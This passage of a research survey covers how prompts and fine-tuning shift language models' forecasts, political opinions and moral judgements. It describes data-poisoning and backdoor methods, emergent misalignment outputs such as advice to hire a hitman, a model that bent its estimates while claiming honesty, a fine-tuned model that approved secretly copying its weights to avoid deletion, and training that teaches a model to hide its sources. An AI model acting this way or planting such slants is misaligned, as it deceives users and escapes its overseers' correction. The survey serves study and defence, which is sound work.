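There is little evidence on steering models' forecasts towards a particular answer. Most of the experiments use events that haven't happened yet, so researchers can measure how the forecasts shift but not whether the shift affects accuracy. The experiments also don't test the same cues on moral questions, so it's unclear whether predictions are easier or harder to steer than moral judgements.

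In a small informal test posted on a forum in 2025, GPT-4o estimated how likely researchers were to solve AI alignment before 2040. Its estimate rose by nearly 30% when the prompt said the user was trying to reassure their audience. Whether the audience was a researcher or a policymaker made little difference. The result is only suggestive, because the test used one question and eight conversations per version of the prompt.

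In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test on recent models. They asked for the probability of each of seven developments, such as the approval by 2040 of a treatment that halts Alzheimer's disease, and collected 100 replies to each prompt. In some prompts, the user claimed to work in the field and to expect the development sooner than most people do. In others, the user was a sceptic. They measured each shift as a share of the largest shift possible in that direction. From a baseline of 40%, for example, the probability can rise by 60 points or fall by 40.

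Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini moved towards believers by 1 to 7% of the distance to 100%, but towards sceptics by 22 to 34% of the distance to 0%. An estimate of 40% could therefore rise to 43% or fall to 28%. DeepSeek moved about half the available distance in either direction. Phan and colleagues picked questions on which earlier tests had shown movement both ways, so these figures overstate the usual effect. They also treat any such shift as a form of cheating, although the opinion of someone in the field is weak evidence and could justify a small change.

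A moral preference can shift a model's answer to a purely factual question, even when the prompt adds no evidence about the answer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send a donation to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would land on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed on the good side about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 58%. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million spots, then kept revising its assumptions until it reached 36 million, just under a threshold of 40 million, while insisting that it was being honest.

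Betley and colleagues found a similar effect with a more realistic question about the chance that the AI bubble would burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the user said they were thinking of investing in Anthropic, Claude's maker, than when the user named another company. GPT models showed no preference for OpenAI.

Models can also give evidence less weight when a prompt presents it as hearsay. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models everyday scenarios, then added a sentence that made a conclusion more or less likely. News of a water festival nearby, for example, makes it less likely that a wet street means rain. The added sentence began either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". With the first wording, the models' probabilities moved in the expected direction by 16 to 29 points on average. The second wording reduced this movement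 by 2 to 9 points in 13 of 15 model set-ups. GPT-6.1 Sol lowered its probability by 24.7 points after an unfavourable fact, but by only 16.5 points when the same fact was presented as hearsay.

Trusting hearsay less is sensible, and Jhang doesn't claim to know how large the difference should be. But hearsay also made GPT-6.1 Sol move in the wrong direction slightly more often (11.7% of cases, compared with 9.2%), which caution about the source alone wouldn't explain.

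## Poisoning a model's opinions through training data

Unlike a cue in a prompt, a slant in the training data changes the model's default answers for every later user, including those who ask neutral questions and know nothing about the data.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on a thousand dialogues in which an assistant approves of doctors who lie to spare a patient distress. Someone may have written the dialogues and added them to the dataset to change the model's answers, which is deliberate poisoning, or the company may have carelessly copied them from a single forum where most people hold this view. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) calls the second case imperfect curation. To imitate it, the researchers had Claude 3 write questions about Joe Biden and answer them as a Fox News personality might, then mixed the results with ordinary text from books. Training data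 can also be slanted without such carelessness. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites work by Ceron and colleagues, who found that most of the political content in models' English training data leaned left.

A slant may also appear only in response to a *trigger*, such as a particular phrase or topic. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one. In some training examples, though, the question starts with "Quartz ledger:" and the answer agrees with the user. The trained model corrects a user who thinks the capital of Peru is Quito, but agrees if the question starts with those two words. Its accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%.

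### A hundred political examples

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, tested whether training a model to lean left or right on one topic shifts its answers on others. Starting from Pew survey questions, they had GPT-4 generate roughly 6,000 questions on six topics, including race, immigration and science, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers with one leaning on one topic, after removing questions that touched on the other five. GPT-4 then classified the models' new answers as left, neutral or right. The bias score, which runs from −1 to 1, is the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning ones.

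The slant spread widely to other topics. For example, training GPT-3.5 on right-leaning answers about race made it lean strongly to the right on science. GPT-3.5 shifted more than Llama 2, and some of its scores on economics moved across almost the whole scale.

Chen and colleagues also trained Llama 2 on smaller sets of slanted answers about gender and sexuality. A hundred left-leaning answers moved its score on immigration from roughly neutral to about −0.7 and pushed its scores on economics and race, which already leaned left, close to −1. A hundred right-leaning answers moved its scores on economics and race well to the right but hardly changed its score on immigration. The model still shifted substantially when 1,000 slanted answers made up only 2% of the training data and the rest came from the synthetic instruction set Alpaca. As in the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, Alpaca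 by itself moved the model to the left.

GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and graded the results, so it may have been recognising its own partisan style. Chen and colleagues therefore gave the models the Political Compass Test too, and the left-trained and right-trained models moved in opposite directions. Opposite shifts are better evidence than a shift in one direction would be, because Kamal and colleagues found that even neutral fine-tuning moves scores on this test.

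A bigger concern is that the researchers' template for collecting answers requested "a response that reflects a distinct political ideology". If they used it throughout, the bias scores measure which side a model takes when told to take one, and its answers without that instruction may have changed less.

### What a slanted model costs

*PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) showed that such training takes few resources. The researchers collected posts from Truth Social, a platform popular with conservatives, and from left-leaning Reddit forums. They used Llama 3 70B to filter the posts and write an instruction to go with each, which produced 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples. They also made smaller sets of 2,800 and 2,300 examples that paired a preferred answer with a rejected one from the other political side.

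They used this material to fine-tune Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on a single graphics card with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of new ones. Reda estimates in Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned* that the work takes about a day on a laptop, and points out that anyone could then offer the resulting model to the public as a chatbot.

The models in *PoliTune* moved in the intended direction on the Political Compass Test and on a 20-point scale scored by GPT-4. After right-leaning training, Mistral called public education a joke. But the 20-point scale relied on only four different questions, about Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders, the Republican Party and the model's own ideology. The training posts were also political, so *PoliTune* shows that a model can learn a slant but gives little evidence about whether it spreads to other subjects.

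Fine-tuning can also move models towards more specific positions than left or right. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) fine-tuned three small models towards positions ranging from progressive left to conservative right. Adding explicit prompts to the fine-tuned models made only a minor difference.

### Favourite teams and political views

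In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) tested whether data with no political content could have a similar effect. One version of Qwen2.5 32B learned to name teams from coastal US states as its favourites (98 examples), and another learned to name teams from the South (99 examples). Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative. Both versions and the original model then rated nine political items, such as their support for gay marriage, from 0 to 9.

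The two fine-tuned models changed in much the same way, and neither leaned clearly towards one party. The original model had put over 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions, while the fine-tuned models spread theirs more widely. Both sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1, where the original nearly always chose 9. Both also often gave 0 to ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, which the original had rated 5.

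When Terry asked the Southern model to explain a rating of 1 for gay marriage, some of its explanations supported the rating, some gave 9 as the correct rating, and some described marriage equality as a human right. The coastal model's explanations were incoherent more often, including one for an abortion rating that was about taco ingredients.

Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions of any kind, since every training answer stated a firm preference. Terry also suggests that training may have made them less coherent. Either could explain why two opposite datasets had similar effects. Training a third model on preferences about another topic, such as favourite colours, would have shown whether sport mattered. Terry trained only one model on each dataset, so some of the change could be specific to those two runs.

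Chen and colleagues got a partisan shift from about the same number of examples, so the content of the examples evidently matters. But the models also differ, and one failed prediction about sports teams doesn't mean other apolitical material is harmless. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) looks for similar effects with economics and music.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is the best-known case of narrow training with broad effects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked it open questions unrelated to code. Its answers included advice to hire a hitman, given to a user who was tired of her husband, and claims that AI should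 enslave humans. About 20% of its answers were *misaligned*, meaning harmful or unethical, compared with none from the original model. For GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

Models trained on secure code didn't develop this behaviour, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The researchers infer that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content. A person who secretly gives customers unsafe code is probably malicious in other ways, and the model seems to generalise similarly from unsafe code to other malicious behaviour.

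Training on bad medical, financial or sporting advice had similar effects in other studies, at rates of up to 40%, so code isn't essential either. Betley and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on number sequences from a model that had been told to be evil, but left that instruction out of the training data. The sequences often contained numbers such as 666 and 911. The newly trained model gave misaligned answers mainly when a question was formatted like the training examples.

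Researchers disagree about why this happens. Betley and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning strengthens internal features shared by many kinds of bad behaviour, including one that resembles a toxic persona. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think that similarity to the training data explains more. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal activity on each test prompt was from its average activity on the training prompts. The smaller the distance, the more harmful the answers were after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Changing the format of the training data from advice to code, or from code to advice, while keeping the content the same, cut misalignment by about half on average.

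The correlation suggests the spread is fairly predictable, though perhaps less so for individual prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20. In the advice datasets, open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the training data. Such prompts leave more room for a harmful answer, which could account for part of the pattern. The two explanations could both be true, since a model could have a harmful persona that only certain prompts bring out.

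### A prompt that reveals what training hid

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested several proposed remedies for emergent misalignment, including mixing the bad training examples with good ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip. When the question was about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

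Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations gave a larger gap. With 20% insecure code in the data, less than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% with a system prompt that required answers in a Python template. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from at most about 2% to 31.2%. The template expresses no opinion and doesn't make the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, but it resembles the insecure code used in fine-tuning.

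Another remedy is to train on good examples afterwards. After 10,000 such examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time, even with the template. Dubiński and colleagues stress that this is ten times the rate without the template, but if the figure covers all three training runs, it amounts to about ten answers in 2,400. Later training on good data therefore nearly solved the problem in this model and worked far better than mixing.

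In *inoculation prompting*, every bad training example comes with an instruction that permits the behaviour, so that the model is less likely to behave that way without the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with the Hitler facts that Berczi and colleagues also used, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In seven of ten training runs, the model called itself Hitler at most 1% of the time when the system prompt was empty, compared with 31% without inoculation. With the instruction restored, the rate was close to 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona back, though results varied a lot between runs.

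The study also qualifies the *Nature* paper's control that used insecure code written for teaching purposes. GPT-4.1 models trained on such code had seemed harmless, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the test question mentioned preparing materials for a class, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o.

These triggers arose unintentionally, because the bad examples shared a feature that the good ones lacked. The same is likely true of many real datasets.

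### Two hundred and fifty documents

Poisoning can also start in pre-training, where the data comes largely from the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned samples. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model means an enormous amount of text.

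The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. With 250 documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data.

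But the documents trained models to produce gibberish, not to express opinions. Linking one phrase to random text is a very simple behaviour, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. Souly and colleagues' smaller experiments didn't involve political or moral views either. They trained models to switch from English to German and, during fine-tuning, to comply with harmful requests, and success again depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples.

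The closest evidence on opinions comes from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024). They planted preferences between products, such as HP printers over Epson ones, and false comparisons, such as that California is larger than Texas. They used no trigger, so the slant would reach anyone who asked. It measurably survived post-training, but the poison made up 0.1% of the data. That is about 100 million of 100 billion training tokens, some 240 times as much text as the 250 documents contained. In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues didn't look for the smallest amount that would work for opinions, so a much smaller amount could be enough. They tested new wordings of the same comparisons but didn't test whether a preference spread to other subjects.

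### Access, amount, persistence and visibility

The threat depends on what access an attacker needs, how much data the attack takes, how long the slant persists and how easily others can see it.

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* that the attacker can be a developer, who has the most access. Someone could fine-tune an open model to favour an ideology and share it on a public platform, where the people who download it often know little about its training data. Outsiders can only publish text and hope that a developer collects it. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text before a snapshot is taken. But Anthropic notes that for most attackers, getting text into the training set is harder than writing enough of it.

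The amount of poisoned data needed depends on the stage of training. A hundred examples can be enough to slant a small model during fine-tuning, when the attacker controls the whole dataset. The only opinion-like attack on pre-training described here poisoned a thousandth of the text. The direction of the slant may also matter, since Das and colleagues found it easier to make a model negative about a topic than positive.

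A planted slant lasts unless further training removes it. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, three of four attacks persisted through post-training, but the fourth, meant to make models comply with harmful requests, did not. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch, but they didn't test post-training. Das and colleagues could remove planted biases, but doing so either made the model less capable or took a lot of extra computation.

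How easily people notice a poisoned opinion depends mostly on its trigger. Without a trigger, the slant appears whenever someone asks about the subject, although a user with no other model to compare may think the answer is neutral. A tester would have to guess a secret trigger phrase, whereas ordinary users set off a topic trigger without knowing. In one method that Das and colleagues tested, an attacker adds an instruction to questions about a politician, such as to describe the politician negatively, and has a capable model answer them. The attacker then deletes the instruction and trains another model on the questions and answers, which makes the prompt's temporary effect permanent.

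Inspecting training data doesn't always reveal poisoning. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a GPT-4.1 model that had been trained on insecure code generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 187. Training a model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, even though they would have looked harmless to a person checking them.

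## Prompting and fine-tuning compared on the same material

Most poisoning experiments compare a model before and after training on slanted data. They show how far the training can shift the model, but not whether pasting some of the data into the prompt would have done the same. A few studies have tested both methods with the same material, and their results differ on which is stronger.

### Five answers against two hundred

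The most detailed comparison on political opinions is *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. The researchers took 200 economics questions, such as what the best tax base is, and prepared a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each. All the answers were in dry academic prose that a content filter would not catch. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set.

For the prompted version, the researchers put five of the 200 questions and answers in the system prompt of the model before fine-tuning. They presented these as the model's own past answers and told it to keep the same perspective and values "across all topics — not just economics". That instruction favours prompting, because the fine-tuned models never received it. The researchers repeated the test with five random draws of examples.

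They call the spread of an outlook to topics missing from the training data *ideological generalisation*. To measure it, a model judge scores each reply from 0 (right) to 1 (left), and the untrained model's average score is subtracted:

Δ(model) = average score of the model − average score of the untrained model

*Amplification* is how much further fine-tuning moves the model than the examples do:

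amplification = Δ(fine-tuned) − Δ(few-shot)

The table gives Δ for new economics questions and for some of the ten other political and social topics. Negative numbers are shifts to the right.

| Topic | Right: fine-tuned | Right: five examples | Left: fine-tuned | Left: five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | −0.23 | −0.22 | +0.26 | +0.22 |
| Criminal justice | −0.31 | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.19 |
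| Environment | −0.22 | −0.11 | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| Health | −0.18 | +0.02 | +0.24 | +0.19 |
| Education | −0.25 | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.17 |
| Average of the ten other topics | −0.21 | −0.01 | +0.20 | +0.15 |

Within economics, five examples shifted the model nearly as much as training on all 200. Averaged over the five draws, the shifts were slightly smaller, at −0.21 and +0.17. The researchers conclude that on other topics, prompting reproduces the direction of the shift from training but not its full size. This fits the left-leaning examples well, since they moved the model left on all ten topics and produced over three quarters of the full shift. But the right-leaning examples barely changed the average, and on criminal justice they moved the model left.

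GPT-4.1's initial political leaning may explain the difference. If the model already leans left, a few examples could be enough to bring out more left-leaning answers, but not to reverse its position on subjects the examples don't mention.

Some of the right-trained model's shift also had nothing to do with the slant of its training answers. Training on the balanced answers moved the model's responses on the ten topics to the right by about 0.05 on average, a quarter of the shift from training on right-leaning answers. The judge may rate writing in the style of an academic economist as slightly right-wing, or GPT-4.1 may itself associate that style with right-wing views.

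The shifts extended to everyday subjects such as holidays and food, but answers about hobbies like jigsaw puzzles barely changed. The shifts also didn't depend on the judge. In 159 forced choices between a left-coded and a right-coded option, the right-trained model chose the left-coded one 23% of the time, the balanced model 60% and the left-trained model 84%.

One result suggests that word associations contribute. On questions such as which way to turn at a fork in the road, the untrained model chose "right" over "left" 44.5% of the time, the right-trained model 49% and the left-trained model 36%. Choices between east and west didn't change.

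### Extreme answers to open questions

The researchers also asked eight open questions that began "What do you think about" and named a group or topic, such as immigrants or gay marriage. They sampled 20 replies to each question and had a model judge label each reply as extreme or not. The right-trained model gave extreme replies 28% of the time, compared with 1% for the left-trained model and 0% for the untrained and balanced models.

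The 28% rate varied a lot by question. It was 70% for one group and zero for two of the questions, and there were only eight questions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 48%. The rate also depended on tone, falling to 2% when the researchers rewrote the same right-leaning content in the style of a chatbot.

The conference poster for *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* concludes that few-shot prompting isn't enough to induce extreme outputs. This is plausible, given how little effect the right-leaning examples had outside economics. But the published rates for the eight questions cover only the fine-tuned models and the model with neither fine-tuning nor examples. The difference between 28% and 0% therefore measures the effect of fine-tuning, not how it compares with prompting.

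### Music, food safety and office advice

Other datasets had even less to do with politics. In one pair, the assistant answered 100 questions about music, either as a fan of country or of pop, indie and hip-hop. Training on the country fan's answers moved the model's positions on the ten topics an average of 0.22 to the right and made 51% of its replies to the open questions extreme. Training on the other fan's answers moved the positions 0.15 to the left.

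A second pair contrasted a classical music snob with someone who enjoys everything. The researchers also tested prompts on this pair, and the results don't fit the general conclusion. With the popular-music answers, five examples in the prompt moved the ten topics about 0.16 to the left on average, as far as fine-tuning did. With the classical answers, fine-tuning moved them very slightly to the right (0.03), while prompting moved them to the left.

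Prompting did worst with a set of food-safety answers that were accurate but sounded like a wellness magazine. On a scale from rigorous (0) to credulous (1), fine-tuning moved answers to new food-safety questions by 0.48, while five examples in the prompt moved them by 0.10. The examples' accuracy may have led the untrained model to keep giving correct advice, whereas training also taught it the attitude behind the tone. Prompting therefore doesn't always recover most of the shift from fine-tuning, even on the subject of the examples.

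Three of the fine-tuning datasets resembled what a business might use. Right- and left-leaning answers to 62 practical finance questions moved the model about three quarters as far as the academic economics answers did. Fifty answers on workplace policy, written like advice from a human resources consultant with a focus on diversity, moved it left 90% as far as the left-leaning economics answers did. On the eight open questions, the model fine-tuned on workplace answers gave no extreme replies, and the one fine-tuned on right-leaning finance answers gave them 8% of the time. The researchers didn't test these datasets as prompts.

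### Another model and another yardstick

A replication on Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model, found weaker effects. Training on right-leaning economics answers moved it by −0.04, and training on left-leaning ones moved it by +0.09. But the balanced answers moved it by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning ones, so this test gives no evidence that the right-wing slant had an effect. The forced choices give better evidence, because Gemma picked the left-coded option 39% of the time before training, 32% after the balanced answers and 21% after the right-leaning ones.

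The effect was also modest on OpinionsQA, the set of Pew survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues used. The researchers measured how closely a model's answers matched those of Democrats and of Republicans, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and subtracted the Republican score from the Democratic one. The difference was +0.05 for GPT-4.1, +0.01 for the right-trained version and +0.07 for the left-trained version. The right-trained model matched Republicans better than before but matched Democrats just as well.

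Mixing the economics answers with an equal number of ordinary helpful ones weakened the effect. The left-trained model kept about half its average shift, while the right-trained model kept almost none and shifted significantly on only two of the ten topics.

### Few-shot prompting as a preview

Testing five examples takes almost no effort, so the researchers suggest using them to preview what fine-tuning on a dataset would do. They tried this on two datasets from other studies.

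In one comparison, training GPT-4.1 to claim that it was conscious had also changed its opinions on related matters, such as whether it minds being shut down. Across 20 such opinions, the fine-tuned model expressed the view 31.5% of the time on average, compared with 27.4% for a model without this fine-tuning that had ten examples in its prompt. When a prompt told the model to pretend to be conscious, the average was 82.3%.

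The two averages are close, but the models often differ on individual opinions. The fine-tuned model favoured AI systems improving themselves in 94% of its answers, compared with 50% for the prompted one. It expressed a desire for more power in 51%, compared with 87% for the prompted one. The typical gap was about 14 points. The examples therefore predicted the overall strength of the effect much better than which opinions would change.

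The other dataset was the insecure code used to demonstrate emergent misalignment. GPT-4.1 scored 94 out of 100 for alignment on eight open questions with examples of this code in the prompt, compared with 88 after fine-tuning, so the prompt did not reproduce the broad misalignment. Earlier attempts to induce it by prompting with code had also failed, but prompting Gemini 3.1 Pro with examples of reckless financial advice did induce it.

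A shift in the preview is therefore a useful warning, but the absence of one is poor evidence that a dataset is harmless. Someone who previewed the right-leaning economics answers would have seen almost no shift outside economics, yet fine-tuning on them produced a model that gave extreme answers to more than a quarter of simple questions.

### A fictional report on moral personhood

In an informal experiment from 2026, prompting had a larger effect than fine-tuning. The researcher invented a report set in 2027. In it, a respected group of scientists concludes that "long-horizon" AI agents, which work for long periods and keep their memories, are moral persons whose interests create real claims on the people who use them.

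The researcher had a model write 6,903 documents consistent with the report, from news articles to patent claims, and fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on them. In the prompted condition, the original Qwen3-32B got only a summary of the report about a page long. Both versions mostly accepted the report's conclusion when asked about it.

The test of moral judgement used a different case, in which an AI has taken money from its user's bitcoin wallet and says it deserved the money for degrading, unpaid work. The researcher asked each version 50 questions about the case, and a model judge decided whether each answer sided more with the human, the AI or neither. Without the summary in its prompt, the untrained model almost never sided with the AI. The fine-tuned model did so in 38% of its answers, and the untrained model with the summary did so considerably more often than that.

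The evidence is limited because the 50 questions were variants of ten, all about one incident, in which the AI had a grievance and the money was the human's. The researcher also held longer test conversations with the fine-tuned model but didn't have the resources to repeat them with the prompted one.

Those conversations show how narrow the trained effect was. In an interview about AI welfare, the fine-tuned model called itself a moral person and approved of secretly copying its weights to avoid deletion, although the report covered only certain advanced systems and not this one. In five workplace scenarios, including one where it had to delete another AI's memory, it behaved much like the untrained model. (Invented tool calls made the results of a sixth hard to interpret.)

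### Why the two results differ

The summary stated a moral conclusion explicitly, while the economics examples left the model to infer a political outlook from remarks about taxes. Explicit prompts also had strong effects in the other study. Telling GPT-4.1 to pretend to be conscious shifted its answers far more than fine-tuning did. Prompting it with a description of a free-market economist moved its economics answers 0.35 to the right, compared with 0.23 for fine-tuning.

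But an explicit prompt can still have less effect than fine-tuning. The matching description of a left-leaning economist moved the model by only 0.13, half as much. Descriptions like this also changed the tone of the answers more than the political views in them, especially on other topics.

The wording of the test questions probably mattered too. In conversation, the fine-tuned Qwen seldom mentioned the report without a cue, such as the year 2027 or the phrase "long-horizon". When a user said they wanted to delete an annoying language model, it replied that this was generally fine. When the user added that the model was a long-horizon agent, it considered whether deletion might resemble ending a person's life. Most of the 50 questions about the theft contained no such cue. The prompted model did not need one because its prompt included the summary each time.

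The economics models didn't need reminders, since their answers about holidays also shifted. The form of the training data may be one reason. These models were trained on chat answers, which show how to reply, whereas Qwen was trained on documents, which describe the world without indicating when the information is relevant. No one has tested this explanation by training models on the same report in both forms.

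GPT-4.1 was also fine-tuned on more examples than it was prompted with (200 answers, four times each, versus five), so some of the measured amplification may come from the extra material. According to the belief-dynamics formula, more examples in the prompt should have narrowed the gap, but the researchers didn't try more than five in the political tests.

Studies that match the amount of data more closely don't find that fine-tuning is generally better. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, compared the two methods using the same models and number of examples. They found that fine-tuned models can generalise well to unfamiliar data, and that earlier studies had made them look worse by comparing models of different sizes.

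*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a training set with putting all or much of that set in its prompt. The facts involved made-up people or nonsense words, so the model couldn't already know them. In one test, the model saw descriptions of fictional celebrities with the name first, then had to supply the name from the description. It was nearly always right with the facts in its prompt and nearly always wrong after fine-tuning. Prompting also did better on simple logical deductions, though the advantage was small in some tests.

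*New News* (2025) likewise found that models made better use of news in their prompts than of the same news learned through plain fine-tuning. These are tests of facts and logic, not opinions, but applying a report about moral personhood to a new case is similar because the model must connect a general claim with a situation the text never mentions.

More training text can't by itself explain the conflicting results. Qwen trained on about 23 million tokens, counting repeats, which is over a hundred times the 180,000 or so for each economics model. Yet Qwen's fine-tuning did worse than a one-page prompt.

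The political and moral experiments also used different models. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) taught many models the grammar of an artificial language by both methods. After fine-tuning, models of different sizes and families performed similarly, but how well they learned from the prompt varied widely, even within a family. A prompt that works on Qwen could therefore have much less effect on GPT-4.1, and neither experiment tested its prompts on the other's model.

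Explicitness and the need for a reminder look like the most important factors, because each has some direct evidence. A proper test would give one model the same outlook in four ways, either stated outright or only implied, and either in the prompt or in the training data.

### Under challenge

The comparison looks different when someone argues with the model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They used either the most convincing of 20 system prompts or fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents mixed with ordinary web text. Both versions applied the facts to new tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven.

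The prompted model often gave up the false fact when another model argued against it for four rounds, or when told to answer from common sense and first principles. The fine-tuned model mostly kept defending the fact, and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. It was less stable when the fact contradicted basic science, as a false law of gravity does.

Personas follow the same pattern. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models 11 characters, such as a sarcastic assistant and a loving one, through either a system prompt or training. They then told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. The prompted models often went back to sounding like ordinary assistants, while the trained ones usually stayed in character. A model judge also rated the trained replies more coherent in 89% of comparisons for Llama and 93%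 for Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma.

These tests are somewhat unfair to prompting. A model that abandons a prompted role when told to is following the newer instruction, which is usually what its developer wants. The results show that a user can undo a prompt by arguing, but they don't mean the prompt was weak before the user objected.

Models are also more open about what they take from a prompt than about what they learn from fine-tuning. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) placed false facts in a labelled part of Qwen3-8B's system prompt. In one test with 80 facts, the ordinary model went along with the false fact in 30% of its answers, and in about three quarters of those it named the prompt as its source. A model fine-tuned on a fact has no prompt to name and presents the fact as its own knowledge.

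### The two routes side by side

Fine-tuning takes little compute at this scale. The 16 training runs on Gemma took 1.3 hours in total on one graphics card, or about five minutes each. Prompting needs no training, but five economics answers add over 1,000 tokens to every request. After about 160 requests, the prompts would have used as many tokens as the fine-tuning run. If each training token counts as ten prompt tokens, the totals are equal after about 1,600 requests, which a busy chatbot could receive in minutes.

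| | Prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Strong on the subject of the prompt; beyond it, left-leaning examples carried over well and right-leaning ones hardly at all | Slanted chat answers affected even everyday topics; a report learned from documents mattered mainly when a question recalled it |
| Size | Usually smaller with a few examples; sometimes larger with an explicit statement | Usually larger than a few examples, with extreme answers in some models |
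| Persistence | Lasts while the text stays in the prompt; often gives way under challenge | Carries over to new conversations and mostly withstands challenge |
| Reversibility | Delete the text | Return to an earlier copy of the model, or train it again with uncertain results |
| Visibility | Anyone who can see the prompt can read it, and the model may cite it; users often can't see a system prompt | Nothing appears in the conversation, so finding it takes comparison with other models or access to the training data |
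| Cost | No training, but extra text in every request | One training run, plus access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service |

### Training a model to believe its prompt

Prompting and fine-tuning can also be combined. Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single model that would treat any fact in its prompt as if it had learned it in training, so that researchers wouldn't need a new training run for each fact. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, and placed each fact in the labelled part of the prompt before the document about it.

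They then tested the model on facts it had not been trained on. The original model acted on such a fact without mentioning the prompt in 9% of answers to simple questions. This share rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after training on 10,000. When challenged repeatedly, the new model maintained the facts better than the original but less well than models trained on a single fact.

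The model mostly didn't store the false facts in its weights. At the training speed the researchers chose, it didn't believe them when the prompt left them out, but faster training made it believe them whether or not the prompt included them. *New News* reports a related effect, in which placing the news before the training text almost completely stopped a model from learning it. Presumably, the model doesn't need to store information that is already in the prompt.

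In a further stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for using a fact without naming the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. The model then mentioned the prompt less often in other tests too. They warn that this reward could teach a model to hide where a claim came from without making it believe the claim more firmly. They intend the method for research, but an operator could use it to change what a chatbot presents as fact by editing one line of a hidden prompt. The chatbot's replies would seldom reveal the change.

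## Deployed chatbots and the people who use them

In most laboratory studies, researchers write every word of the prompt and stop once they have the model's answer. A commercial chatbot's reply also depends on the company's hidden instructions, web searches and often the user's earlier conversations. Finding out whether the reply changes anyone's mind requires experiments on people.

### ChatGPT with and without its memory

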